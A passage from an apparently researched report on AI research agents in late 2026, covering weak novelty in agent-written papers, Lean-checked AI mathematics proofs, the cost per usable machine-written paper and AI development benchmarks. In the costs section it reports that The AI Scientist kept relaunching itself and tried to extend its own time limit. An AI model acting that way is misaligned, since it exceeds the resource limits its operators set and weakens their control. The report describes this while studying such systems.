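2. It listed at least six technologies that had first become possible around 2024 or later, looked for fields outside computer science where each might remove an obstacle, and wrote at least twelve more questions.
3. It revised or dropped questions that existing work had already covered, that it could not check against public data, or whose answers followed from definitions.
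4. It sent the best five to another model, GPT-6 Astra, for criticism, and then chose one.

Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed each draft and reran its analysis before the agent revised the draft. Each of the five runs produced a finished paper without human research advice, and Fujimura reports them all.

The agents wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, but their final choices covered a much narrower range. Four of the five papers used satellite embeddings, numerical summaries of what satellites record about each patch of land over a year. Two of those also used the same inventory of American wetlands. The procedure made this overlap more likely because it required a recent technology with freely available data and known answers to check against.

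Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, then graded the final papers. They could search the web for earlier work but could not see the code. On a five-point scale, they gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. One paper's question, for example, was how closely published weather forecasts for single places limit the chance that several places get too hot at once, and much of the answer followed mathematically. No human has yet graded the papers. AI reviewers have mostly been too generous in other studies, so low marks from them are easier to believe than high ones.

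The agents' choice of question also depended heavily on how Fujimura described the area. In an early trial with computer science as the field, 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or duplicate data, topics that resembled the limits on its own computer. After Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence about problems in society, 14 of 15 candidates were about such problems. Other instructions changed at the same time, so the sentence may not explain the whole shift.

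A much larger experiment, described in Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), had similar results. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. The agents were better at finding mistakes than new insights. Of the 62 agents in the laboratory that started the project, 20 openly corrected one of their own claims before they published the study. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes the research as rigorous but in need of human guidance. People chose the topics, and most of the experiments used fairly small language models, so the agents weren't solely responsible for how narrow the work was.

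In political science, the agents seem to be weaker at choosing questions than at designing studies. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI output with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Most human researchers would presumably fail this very demanding standard too.

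### Ideas that look new on paper

In an earlier study, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto worked with more than 100 language-processing researchers in 2024. According to Fujimura's summary, the reviewers judged ideas from language models more novel than those of human experts, though slightly less feasible. In 2025 the same three researchers reported that the AI ideas lost their advantage when the ideas were carried out.

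The 2024 ratings measured how new an idea seemed in a written proposal, an easier test than any in the 2026 studies. The 2024 models are long out of date, but the shadow evaluations had similar results. Both graders found the agent's first hypotheses reasonable and interesting, and problems began when the first experiments failed.

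## Mathematics papers whose proofs a computer can check

AI systems have done far better in mathematics than in the open-ended machine-learning research tested in the shadow evaluations. In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic solved or made progress on hundreds of open problems and wrote up the proofs as papers. These papers need a different kind of audit. A computer can check whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones, without needing logs or data.

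Most mathematicians who write proofs a computer can check use Lean, a programming language and proof checker from 2013. In a formal proof, the computer checks every step down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Authors can cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, a shared library.

Translating a proof into such a language used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a model had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The model followed a 1995 account of the original argument, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), so the mathematics was not new. But the translation showed that a company could have long proofs checked without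 years of human labour.

### What a Lean check settles

Lean code contains a statement and a proof, and Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement as written. A person still has to check that the statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

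Lean accepts those two lines as a meaningful statement, but the statement is false, so Lean would reject any attempted proof and the error does little harm. A true statement that is easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean would accept its proof.

Comparing the statements takes much more work when Mathlib lacks the definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the hardest ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

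Lean is also a program, and it has had at least one soundness bug, meaning a bug that could let it accept an invalid proof. Buzzard recommends compiling AI-generated code independently, which can be difficult. His computer ran out of memory compiling the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to give him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Ten results in August

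OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least ten years. The results include better limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about infinite groups, and the first proof that there are non-sofic groups, which no finite structure can approximate well.

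An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found the arguments. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model later translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for correctness but did not claim human authorship, because it said doing so would misrepresent how the proofs were produced.

Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. The ten selected successes show what the model can do, but not how often it succeeds.

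Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that some mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct. One of them, Fournier-Facio, said that OpenAI now takes part in high-level research and should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI replied that it was meeting those standards and would make small updates. Lean can't resolve this kind of dispute because it checks only the logic of a proof.

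### The 722 manuscripts of October

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a newer internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. This time it reported how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The published results therefore cover roughly 9% of the problems, and some are only partial progress. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

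OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). It withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. The changes included repaired proofs and corrected theorem statements.

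About 45% of the 722 papers had Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. Xena still counted only three withdrawals in mid-November, which is less than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without code. This is not a reliable error rate, because probably few people have read most of those papers closely.

Some of the code also covers less than the paper does. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38, or about one in eight, have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, so a paper with Lean code doesn't necessarily have a verified main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

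### A worked example: VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, less than four hours apart. The conjecture, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant.

The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products made by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. Gil (2026) works out in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* that the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9 has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

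A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion products. The determinant is faster to compute because subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change it, so one can turn enough entries into zeros that only one product needs computing. The same step can change the permanent. A two-by-two table of ones has a permanent of 2, but subtracting the first row from the second makes it 0.

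Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut using only addition and multiplication. He stated this precisely using arithmetic circuits, which start with the table's entries and fixed constants and add or multiply two earlier results at each step. Roughly, VP contains the formulas that circuits can compute in a number of steps below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰, where n is the number of rows. VNP also contains sums over exponentially many cases, if each case is easy to compute. The permanent is in VNP, so proving that it needs more steps than any fixed power of n also proves that VP and VNP are different.

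Researchers had made little progress on this for 40 years, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). AI systems then improved on several related results within four months.

| When | What the result limits | Minimum for an n × n permanent |
|---|---|---|
| By 1983 | Steps in a circuit | About n² log n |
| August 2026, OpenAI | Steps in a formula, a circuit that can use each intermediate result only once | About n⁴ / log n |
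| October 2026, OpenAI | Rows needed to rewrite the permanent as a determinant | About n³ |
| November 2026, OpenAI | Steps in a circuit | exp(c (log n)^(5/4)) |
| November 2026, Anthropic | Steps in a circuit | exp(c (log n)^(4/3)) |

In the last two rows, c is a positive constant. The earlier limits are no higher than a fixed power of n, so none of them rules out a circuit with n⁵ steps. The November results do, for large enough n. Because nᵏ equals exp(k log n), one can rewrite Anthropic's limit as

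n^(c (log n)^(1/3)).

The exponent now grows with n, so the limit eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. But the exponent grows very slowly, doubling only when n is replaced by n⁸. The best known method for computing the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the true difficulty could still be far higher than the new limits.

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a first account of how the proofs work. Both proofs first compress the computation in a complicated way and then use diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Georg Cantor used it in 1891 to show that the real numbers cannot all be listed. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, expects diagonalization to get the proofs past the "natural proofs" barrier, a theorem from the 1990s about why many standard arguments fail on problems like this.

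Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme Ketan Mulmuley developed for the determinant version of the question. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge considers the advance far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. This is better evidence of originality than the problem's age, since a model could have solved an old problem by finishing what people had started.

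*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper has 70 pages, about 73,000 lines of Lean and no human author, though employees helped with the presentation. OpenAI's paper has about 440,000 lines of Lean. The two companies each wrote their own statement of the theorem in Lean, which makes it less likely that both proved the wrong statement.

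The more famous question of whether P equals NP is still open. It concerns ordinary computers, which can manipulate the individual bits of a number as well as add and multiply. Varun Kanade of Oxford told New Scientist that settling it will need new methods. In June, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow had argued that an AI proof was not imminent (*Respect the P v NP Problem*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP rose only from 95% to 96%, but after further results the next day he wrote that a proof was "not far".

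### Why AI does better here than in machine-learning research

Part of the answer is that failures are easier to discard in mathematics. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and publish the results on a tenth of them because people and programs can check whether a proof works. It is hard to tell which machine learning papers are sound. For example, the ICLR workshop referees liked a paper whose test data overlapped with its training data.

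The low success rate also means that both shadow evaluations could have failed by chance. If agents succeeded on 9% of machine-learning questions, two attempts would both fail about 82% of the time. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the results of the 283 papers from FARS and ResearchArena, very few of which came close to the standard of a leading conference. However, older models wrote those papers.

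Checking can't supply the ideas, though. In August, the model found its arguments before it translated them into Lean, and more than half of the October papers had no Lean code at all. In February, OpenAI had tried, without Lean, the ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts thought at least five of the proofs were probably right but rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about. The model could already write some research-level proofs, but OpenAI couldn't reliably tell which were correct. Exact checking probably also helps during training, because a model can practise on problems that a program marks without error.

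Mathematicians also provide AI systems with unusually good questions, having already worked out what to prove and why it matters. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1. It predicts that if the output of a simple polynomial varies enough, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it. They also proved that, if the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can answer yes-or-no questions on most inputs by reading at most about a fixed power of the amount of data a quantum computer needs to read. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an AI system proved the conjecture in November.

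The agents in the shadow evaluations also got their questions from experts, but those questions were open enough that the agents could settle for narrower claims. A model working on a conjecture can settle for proving a special case, but then anyone can see that it hasn't proved the conjecture.

The lack of experiments in mathematics probably matters less than it seems. A failed proof attempt uses only tokens, while a training run can take hours. But the agents in the shadow evaluations still had plenty of time and API credit when they dropped their first ideas, so these limits did not stop them. A bigger problem is that a failed experiment is ambiguous, since the idea may be wrong, the code may have a bug, or the settings may be poor.

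Random variation between training runs also makes it unclear whether a higher score reflects a real improvement. In Epoch AI's test, agents could raise their scores just by repeating runs. Lean rejects an invalid proof however many times an agent submits it.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because stronger unreleased models produced most of the mathematics. After the August results, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that it was unclear how much better Astra was at mathematics than the public models. Nobody has published a test of one model on both kinds of research, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models. The precise questions and exact checks are still the most likely main cause, because they remove the decisions that the agents in the shadow evaluations handled worst.

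### What mathematicians think of the proofs

Mathematicians have had to revise their views of the originality of AI proofs as new results have appeared. In May, OpenAI used a model to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who credited the model's success to "superhuman levels of patience" and a wide knowledge of existing techniques. On this view, the model succeeded by trying approaches that people had thought weren't worth their time.

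That description fits some later proofs less well. One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can find even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages that her husband Aaronson quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she describes the central construction as "completely new" and bizarre, unlike the ones researchers in the field normally use. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists.

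Some of the answers were also surprising. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI's model found a way to multiply two n × n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps, and that in November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Many experts had been confident that the exponent could be brought arbitrarily close to 2. Because people posed the question, the result is evidence that the model can find original solutions, but it is little evidence about whether the model can choose important problems.

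The writing gets much worse reviews. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and she had to ask Astra to piece together one key claim from statements scattered across the paper. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better citations and explanations in future releases.

Lean code doesn't make a proof easier to understand. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis from Anthropic models working with Levent Alpöge comes with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. Aaronson trusts proofs from the two companies by default, but he thinks it may take years to understand them.

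Noga Alon of Princeton told Scientific American that an AI proof of a well-known conjecture about graphs was surprisingly short. But even a short proof takes effort to read. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved one researcher's open problem in about an hour, and in *Even more on AI and math* the researcher calls it unfortunate that the proof contains more than seven pages of mathematics.

The October release multiplied that work by several hundred. A group called the Human Mathematics Association said mathematicians had not asked for the mass release, called it a display of power, and urged them to stop working with OpenAI. Fields Medalist Terence Tao shared the statement, according to 金融界. Seven experts on formal proof are more optimistic about AI, but warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that rushing to translate all of mathematics into code would probably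 do lasting damage.

Some researchers now leave the explanation to people. At Axiom, the AI produces the Lean proof and mathematicians write the accompanying paper, and peer-reviewed journals have accepted some of the results, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did something similar in November with an algorithm for the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network. They credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked the proof carefully, then simplified and clarified it.

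## What a machine-written paper costs

Published figures for the cost of one machine-written paper range from $1.43 to about $1,120. Part of the gap exists because some systems run experiments for days and others run a few small tests. The rest comes from differences in what each team counted. A full account includes token costs, GPU time at rental rates, failed attempts, and the time of the people who check the result. Most teams report token costs, some report GPU costs, and hardly any put a price on the checking.

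### Tokens and their price

AI companies charge different prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. *ReproBridge* (2026), a study of how to package research code so that agents can reproduce the results, lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Rereading text that the company has recently processed and cached costs $0.50 per million tokens.

The cache price matters most for agents, because they reread almost everything at every step. An agent that takes 200 steps with 100,000 tokens of instructions, code and logs in its context reads 20 million tokens, which would cost $100 at the full price but $10 from the cache. The total number of tokens is therefore a poor predictor of the cost.

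A model with a lower price per token doesn't necessarily save much money. In *ReproBridge*'s reproduction runs, Opus 5 used 3.0 billion tokens and cost $3,480. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about a third as much per token but used 8.5 billion tokens on the same papers, so its total cost was only 9% lower.

The public price can also be far above what a user pays. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes seven runs in which Claude translated mathematics papers into a form that a proof checker can verify. The runs would have cost $13,681 at API prices, but the researchers used subscriptions that cost them about $1,200 over six months. The amount of computing was the same either way, so a paper made on a $20 subscription, like Wheeler's in criminology, may cost more to produce than the user paid.

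### Graphics processors

Papers also use different GPU rental rates. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can rebuild AI tools for biology, uses $1.62 an hour. *NanoResearch* (2026), an automated research system, assumes $2. *AIProver* (2026), another project on translating mathematics for proof checkers, uses $6.88, Amazon's list price for an H100 chip on 24 September 2026. All three rates may be reasonable because chip speeds and contract lengths differ, but the choice of rate can change the hardware bill by a factor of four.

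The *AIProver* experiments ran on a shared cluster that charges users in service units, not dollars. A team using such a cluster has to come up with its own dollar price for the hardware, and can easily leave the hardware out of its cost estimate.

The balance between GPU costs and model fees depends on the field. *MatHarness* (2026) describes an automated materials science study that used about 970 GPU-hours for quantum-mechanical simulations. These would cost about $1,940 at $2 an hour, or about $6,700 at Amazon's H100 price. Nobody kept a full count of the tokens, but the model fees are estimated at a few tens of dollars at most. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises existing papers for about $65 each. Most of that goes on model fees, although each revision takes nine hours on one GPU.

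Agents can also waste computing resources unexpectedly. Yamada and colleagues report that in one run The AI Scientist saved a copy of its model at every training update, which filled nearly a terabyte of storage. In another run, it kept relaunching itself. When experiments ran too long, it sometimes tried to extend the time limit instead of shortening the experiment.

### The cost of a usable paper

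A paper that nobody can use still costs money to make and to check. If one paper in ten passes, someone has to make and check ten on average to get a good one. This gives

cost per usable paper = (production cost + checking cost) / share that pass.

The production cost has to include runs that never led to a paper. If a system makes papers for $10 each, checking costs $500 per paper and 5% pass, one usable paper would cost $10,200, because 20 have to be made and checked. Halving the production cost would save $100, while doubling the pass rate would save $5,100.

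FARS is the best system for estimating the cost per paper, because its accounts include both tokens and hardware. Tang and colleagues report that the public run lasted 417 hours, used 21.6 billion tokens and cost about $186,000. It produced 166 papers, one every two and a half hours on average, at about $1,120 and 130 million tokens each. If all 160 GPUs ran the whole time, they used 66,720 GPU-hours, or 402 per paper. This is a maximum, since some GPUs were probably idle at times.

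Tang and colleagues don't say how much of the total cost went to GPUs and how much to tokens, but if Analemma paid for every GPU throughout the run, the total implies a price of at most $2.79 per GPU-hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, the GPUs would account for 72% of the total and leave about $53,000 for tokens. Repeating the run on H100s at Amazon's list price would cost about $459,000 for the GPUs alone.

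The $1,120 does not include salaries for the people who built FARS or pay for the reviewers, who were volunteers. If three experts each spent four hours checking a paper and its files at $100 an hour, the review would cost $1,200, slightly more than producing the paper.

| Share of papers averaging the acceptance mark | Cost per such paper, production only | With $1,200 of checking per paper |
|---|---|---|
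| 16 of 140 (all reviewed papers) | $9,800 | $20,300 |
| 2 of 95 (at least two reviewers) | $53,200 | $110,200 |

The second row is the better estimate because one generous reviewer isn't enough to get a paper past the threshold. But it is based on only two papers. If three had passed, the production cost would be about $35,000, and if only one had, it would be about $106,000.

For comparison, three months of full-time work by one researcher would cost about $48,000 at the same $100 an hour. A PhD student costs much less, but most papers have several authors. FARS was faster than a person but, at this standard, not clearly cheaper.

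### Papers for about ten dollars

Several teams report costs about a hundred times lower than those of FARS. Lu and colleagues put the original AI Scientist at $10 to $15 per paper in 2024. The three agents in ResearchArena wrote 117 papers for about $1,000, or $9 each. *Spark-to-Paper* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of $8.10, 11.9 million tokens and 3.2 hours per paper for a set of reusable research instructions that runs inside Claude Code.

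*NanoResearch* reports the lowest costs. Its system cost $4.16 per topic at first and $1.43 by the third round, as it reused skills and notes from earlier projects. In the same paper, the template-free AI Scientist cost $6.04 ($3.75 in model fees and $2.29 for GPUs). But it used little more than one GPU-hour per topic in that comparison, whereas Yamada and colleagues describe runs of several hours to more than fifteen, so a full run probably costs more.

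Costs for single results in other fields have similar gaps. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard. The model took 60 hours.

| Work | Reported cost | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, 2024 | $10–15 per paper | Weak papers, staff, probably hardware |
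| ResearchArena | About $9 per paper | Human inspection, probably hardware |
| FARS | About $1,120 per paper | Staff, reviewers |
| Shadow evaluations | $3,000 API budget per run | GPU rental, pilot runs, expert grading |
| OpenAI's ten proofs of August 2026 | About $2,000 in tokens | Problems the model failed to solve, staff |
| Attack on HAWK | About $100,000 in usage costs | The researcher's time |

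Zhang and colleagues don't break down ResearchArena's reported cost per paper, but it seems to exclude hardware. An average run took eight hours, and reserving a GPU for that long at $2 an hour would cost $16, which is more than the whole reported cost. This isn't certain, because the older chips in the main runs may rent for less and five of the 13 topics needed no GPU. Zhang and colleagues also say their papers cost about a hundredth as much as those from FARS, but this comparison is probably unfair because the FARS figures include a GPU cluster.

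The formula can't be applied to ResearchArena, because the human inspectors passed none of its papers. If the true pass rate were 2.5%, about the highest that fits a result of none in 117, a usable paper would cost $360 to produce. Checking every paper at $1,200 each would raise that to about $48,000, nearly all of it for reviewers' time. At that price for checking, making papers a hundred times more cheaply would barely reduce the total if so few of them pass.

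The AI Scientist's workshop success looks cheaper, partly because the standard was lower. The system wrote 37 manuscripts, and one scored high enough for acceptance. At $6 to $15 each, the writing would have cost about $220 to $560. This excludes the experiments that never reached a manuscript and the time people spent reading the drafts and inspecting the code. Yamada and colleagues note that they would have spent more if they had let the system finish everything instead of discarding weak work at each stage.

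Kirgis and colleagues report that in the shadow evaluations, the Personas agent used just over a third of its $3,000 in API credit (roughly $1,000) and the TabPFN agent used about 40% (roughly $1,200). The agents also used hundreds of GPU-hours. Each had a $60 credit for a commercial AI review, which only one used. Grading took the experts days. At $100 an hour, two eight-hour days of grading would cost $1,600, more than either agent's API bill.

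The cost given for OpenAI's proofs covers only successful attempts. If the success rate was about 9%, as in the October release, and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the full cost per solved problem is about eleven times the cost of one attempt.

The HAWK attack cost about $1,700 an hour, which is unusually high. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one shadow evaluation with several GPT-5.6 Sol agents working together, the run cost roughly $60 an hour. Anthropic's model may have cost more per token, but many copies were probably also working in parallel. A result that takes 60 hours can therefore require far more computing than the time suggests.

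### Cheaper ways to check

Checking makes up so much of these totals that automating part of it could save more than cheaper tokens would. Agents can already rerun other people's work for modest sums. The 72 attempts in *ReproBAIT* cost $21.06 on average, split about evenly between model fees and GPUs. Averages for each pairing of model and tool ranged from $2.33 to $54.28. These averages include every attempt, whether or not it succeeded. Better packaging helps a little, cutting the model fees for reproducing results by 17% to 24% in *ReproBridge*.

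Some checks can run while the system is still writing. Qian and colleagues planted unsupported claims in manuscripts to test their system. Single-pass drafting caught 14% of them, and the full set of integrity checks and reviews caught 92%. About a quarter of the problems raised by the AI reviewer were false alarms. Such checks are evidently affordable for a system that costs $8.10 per paper, though the test covered only planted claims, not the subtler errors that agents make themselves.

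Verifying a mathematics paper costs more. The seven translations in *Beyond the Library* averaged about $1,950 at API prices, and two of the later ones cost $438 and $2,481. The average is comparable to the $1,200 assumed for three human reviewers, but the proof checker checks every step. Someone still has to confirm that the translated theorem matches the original.

For other papers, a team could use an AI reviewer to choose which ones people should read. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer would still let through about half of the weak papers if it did as well on them as on ICLR 2025 submissions. If running it cost almost nothing, it would lower the cost of a usable FARS paper from $20,300 to about $18,800. The saving is small because the reviewer would reject about one good paper in six, and each had already cost $1,120. Rough screening helps most when papers cost little to make and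 a lot to read. ResearchArena's papers cost $9 each, and at the assumed 2.5% pass rate, screening would lower the cost of a usable one from about $48,000 to $31,000.

### Whether more compute buys better papers

A higher budget could pay for itself if it raised the share of papers that pass. Yamada and colleagues found some support for this in a test on only two image datasets, where the automated reviewer gave The AI Scientist's papers higher scores when the system could try more experiments. But a system that runs more experiments also has more chances to find a result that looks good by luck, and a reviewer without the files can't easily tell that from real progress.

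After rerunning Codex on faster hardware, Zhang and colleagues concluded instead that compute was not the bottleneck and that Codex designs poor experiments. Codex wrote three new papers on each of the eight GPU topics, using H100 chips instead of the older A6000. The average score from AI reviewers with access to the files fell from 4.50 to 4.26. Scores rose slightly on three topics, stayed the same on one and fell on four, including a full-point drop for papers on datasets and benchmarks.

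The rerun is a weak test of whether a bigger budget helps. It had the same budget as the original runs, and the study lists the hardware as one H100 in one place and eight in another, so it is unclear how much extra computing Codex had. Codex was also the agent least likely to benefit, because it planned only about half as many experiments as Claude Code and Kimi Code.

In the shadow evaluations, the two Claude Opus 4.8 agents underspent, but GPT-5.6 Sol used up all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the credit trying out hypotheses and only began to scale up a promising one when the money was running low. A few hundred dollars remained for writing, enough for a couple of drafts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way as the others, so neither underspending nor overspending explains the failures by itself.

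The 24-hour extension didn't fix the Opus agents' papers either. The Personas agent spent nine hours of it trying a new method on three GPUs, which failed. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively think more time or money would not have changed the results much. One day is short compared with the months the original authors spent, but the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and the reasoning, which a larger budget doesn't directly fix.

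More reasoning at each step helped. The two pilot runs without extended reasoning ended after a few days and produced papers that Kirgis and colleagues didn't think were worth sending to the experts. So it matters whether extra tokens are used to think before an experiment or to defend a weak result afterwards.

Repeated revision has mixed effects. The $65 cost per paper in *AppliedScientist* includes five rounds of AI review, new experiments and rewriting. In five of the papers, the AI reviewer's scores went up and down between rounds, and the last version was never the best. One of the five never beat its original score. Part of the best version's apparent improvement must be luck, since the highest of five noisy scores tends to be too high. Still, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a separate tool, rated the best version above the original in four of the five cases, so the revisions probably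 helped somewhat.

In ResearchArena, the benefit of self-correction depended on the stage. When agents revised their experiments, the scores they gave their own work rose in 78% to 91% of rounds, by about two points on average. When Claude Code revised its writing, its scores did not change on average. Self-correction took only 3% to 8% of the total time, so the agents could have done more of it. Despite the higher scores, most of the papers failed the later checks.

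Whether extra spending is worthwhile also depends on the paper's original cost. If Analemma spent twice as much on making each FARS paper, the combined cost of making and checking it would rise by 48%, and Analemma would need to raise the pass rate from 11.4% to about 17% to break even. If a ResearchArena paper cost $90 to make instead of $9, the combined cost would rise by only 7%. A small improvement in the pass rate would cover that, so systems that spend about $10 a paper are probably spending too little.

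## AI and human researchers compared on AI development tasks

A company can speed up AI development without anyone writing a paper. If an engineer finds a way to train a language model in 3% less time, every later training run benefits, whether or not the change is interesting enough to publish. Small gains also multiply, so twenty changes of that size would cut training time almost in half (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54).

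Much AI development work has a numerical target. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses one example, the NanoGPT speedrun, as a test. Entrants train a small language model on eight GPUs, aiming to bring its loss on unseen text down to 3.28 as fast as they can. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. At 3.28, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.

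In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents change the program that trains a small model. Each experiment takes five minutes on one GPU, so a single GPU could run nearly 300 a day. On tasks like this, an agent can test many mediocre ideas and keep the few that work, which requires less of the judgement that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked.

### Agents that improve training methods

In RE-Bench (2024), agents and human experts worked on the same seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits, and a program scored the results.

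By 2026, agents were beating human results on some AI development tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues list two cases in their survey of earlier work. The company Prime Intellect had agents run a large automated search over training set-ups for the NanoGPT speedrun, and the agents beat the human baseline. In the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, agents worked in parallel on how to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. This task is a stand-in for the safety problem that people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. These agents also outperformed people, but Kirgis and colleagues call the human comparison "bounded", so people might have done better with fewer restrictions.

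A large search can beat a human result just by trying more options, so these cases don't show that agents do the work more cheaply. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites a July 2026 study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which measured cost-effectiveness on NanoGPT. Jaffe and Sherburn report that agents were approaching the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on such optimisation tasks.

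### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn created the TasteVal benchmark to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code. It has eight open-ended tasks in areas such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making them resist hostile prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers, but published an unused task as an example.

In that task, the researcher picks 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss on clean text in all nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and both languages count equally in the score. Giving each language the same share would mean using all the Zulu text more than four times. The researcher has to decide whether that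 much repetition is worthwhile and how much of the spam and boilerplate to remove.

The model or person under test describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each attempt can use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours, within an overall limit of 120 hours. The researcher sees scores on one set of data, but the final result comes from a hidden set.

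Separating the two roles doesn't seem to have limited the models' performance. When Opus 4.8 did the whole job itself, it was about as efficient as when it worked through the coding agent.

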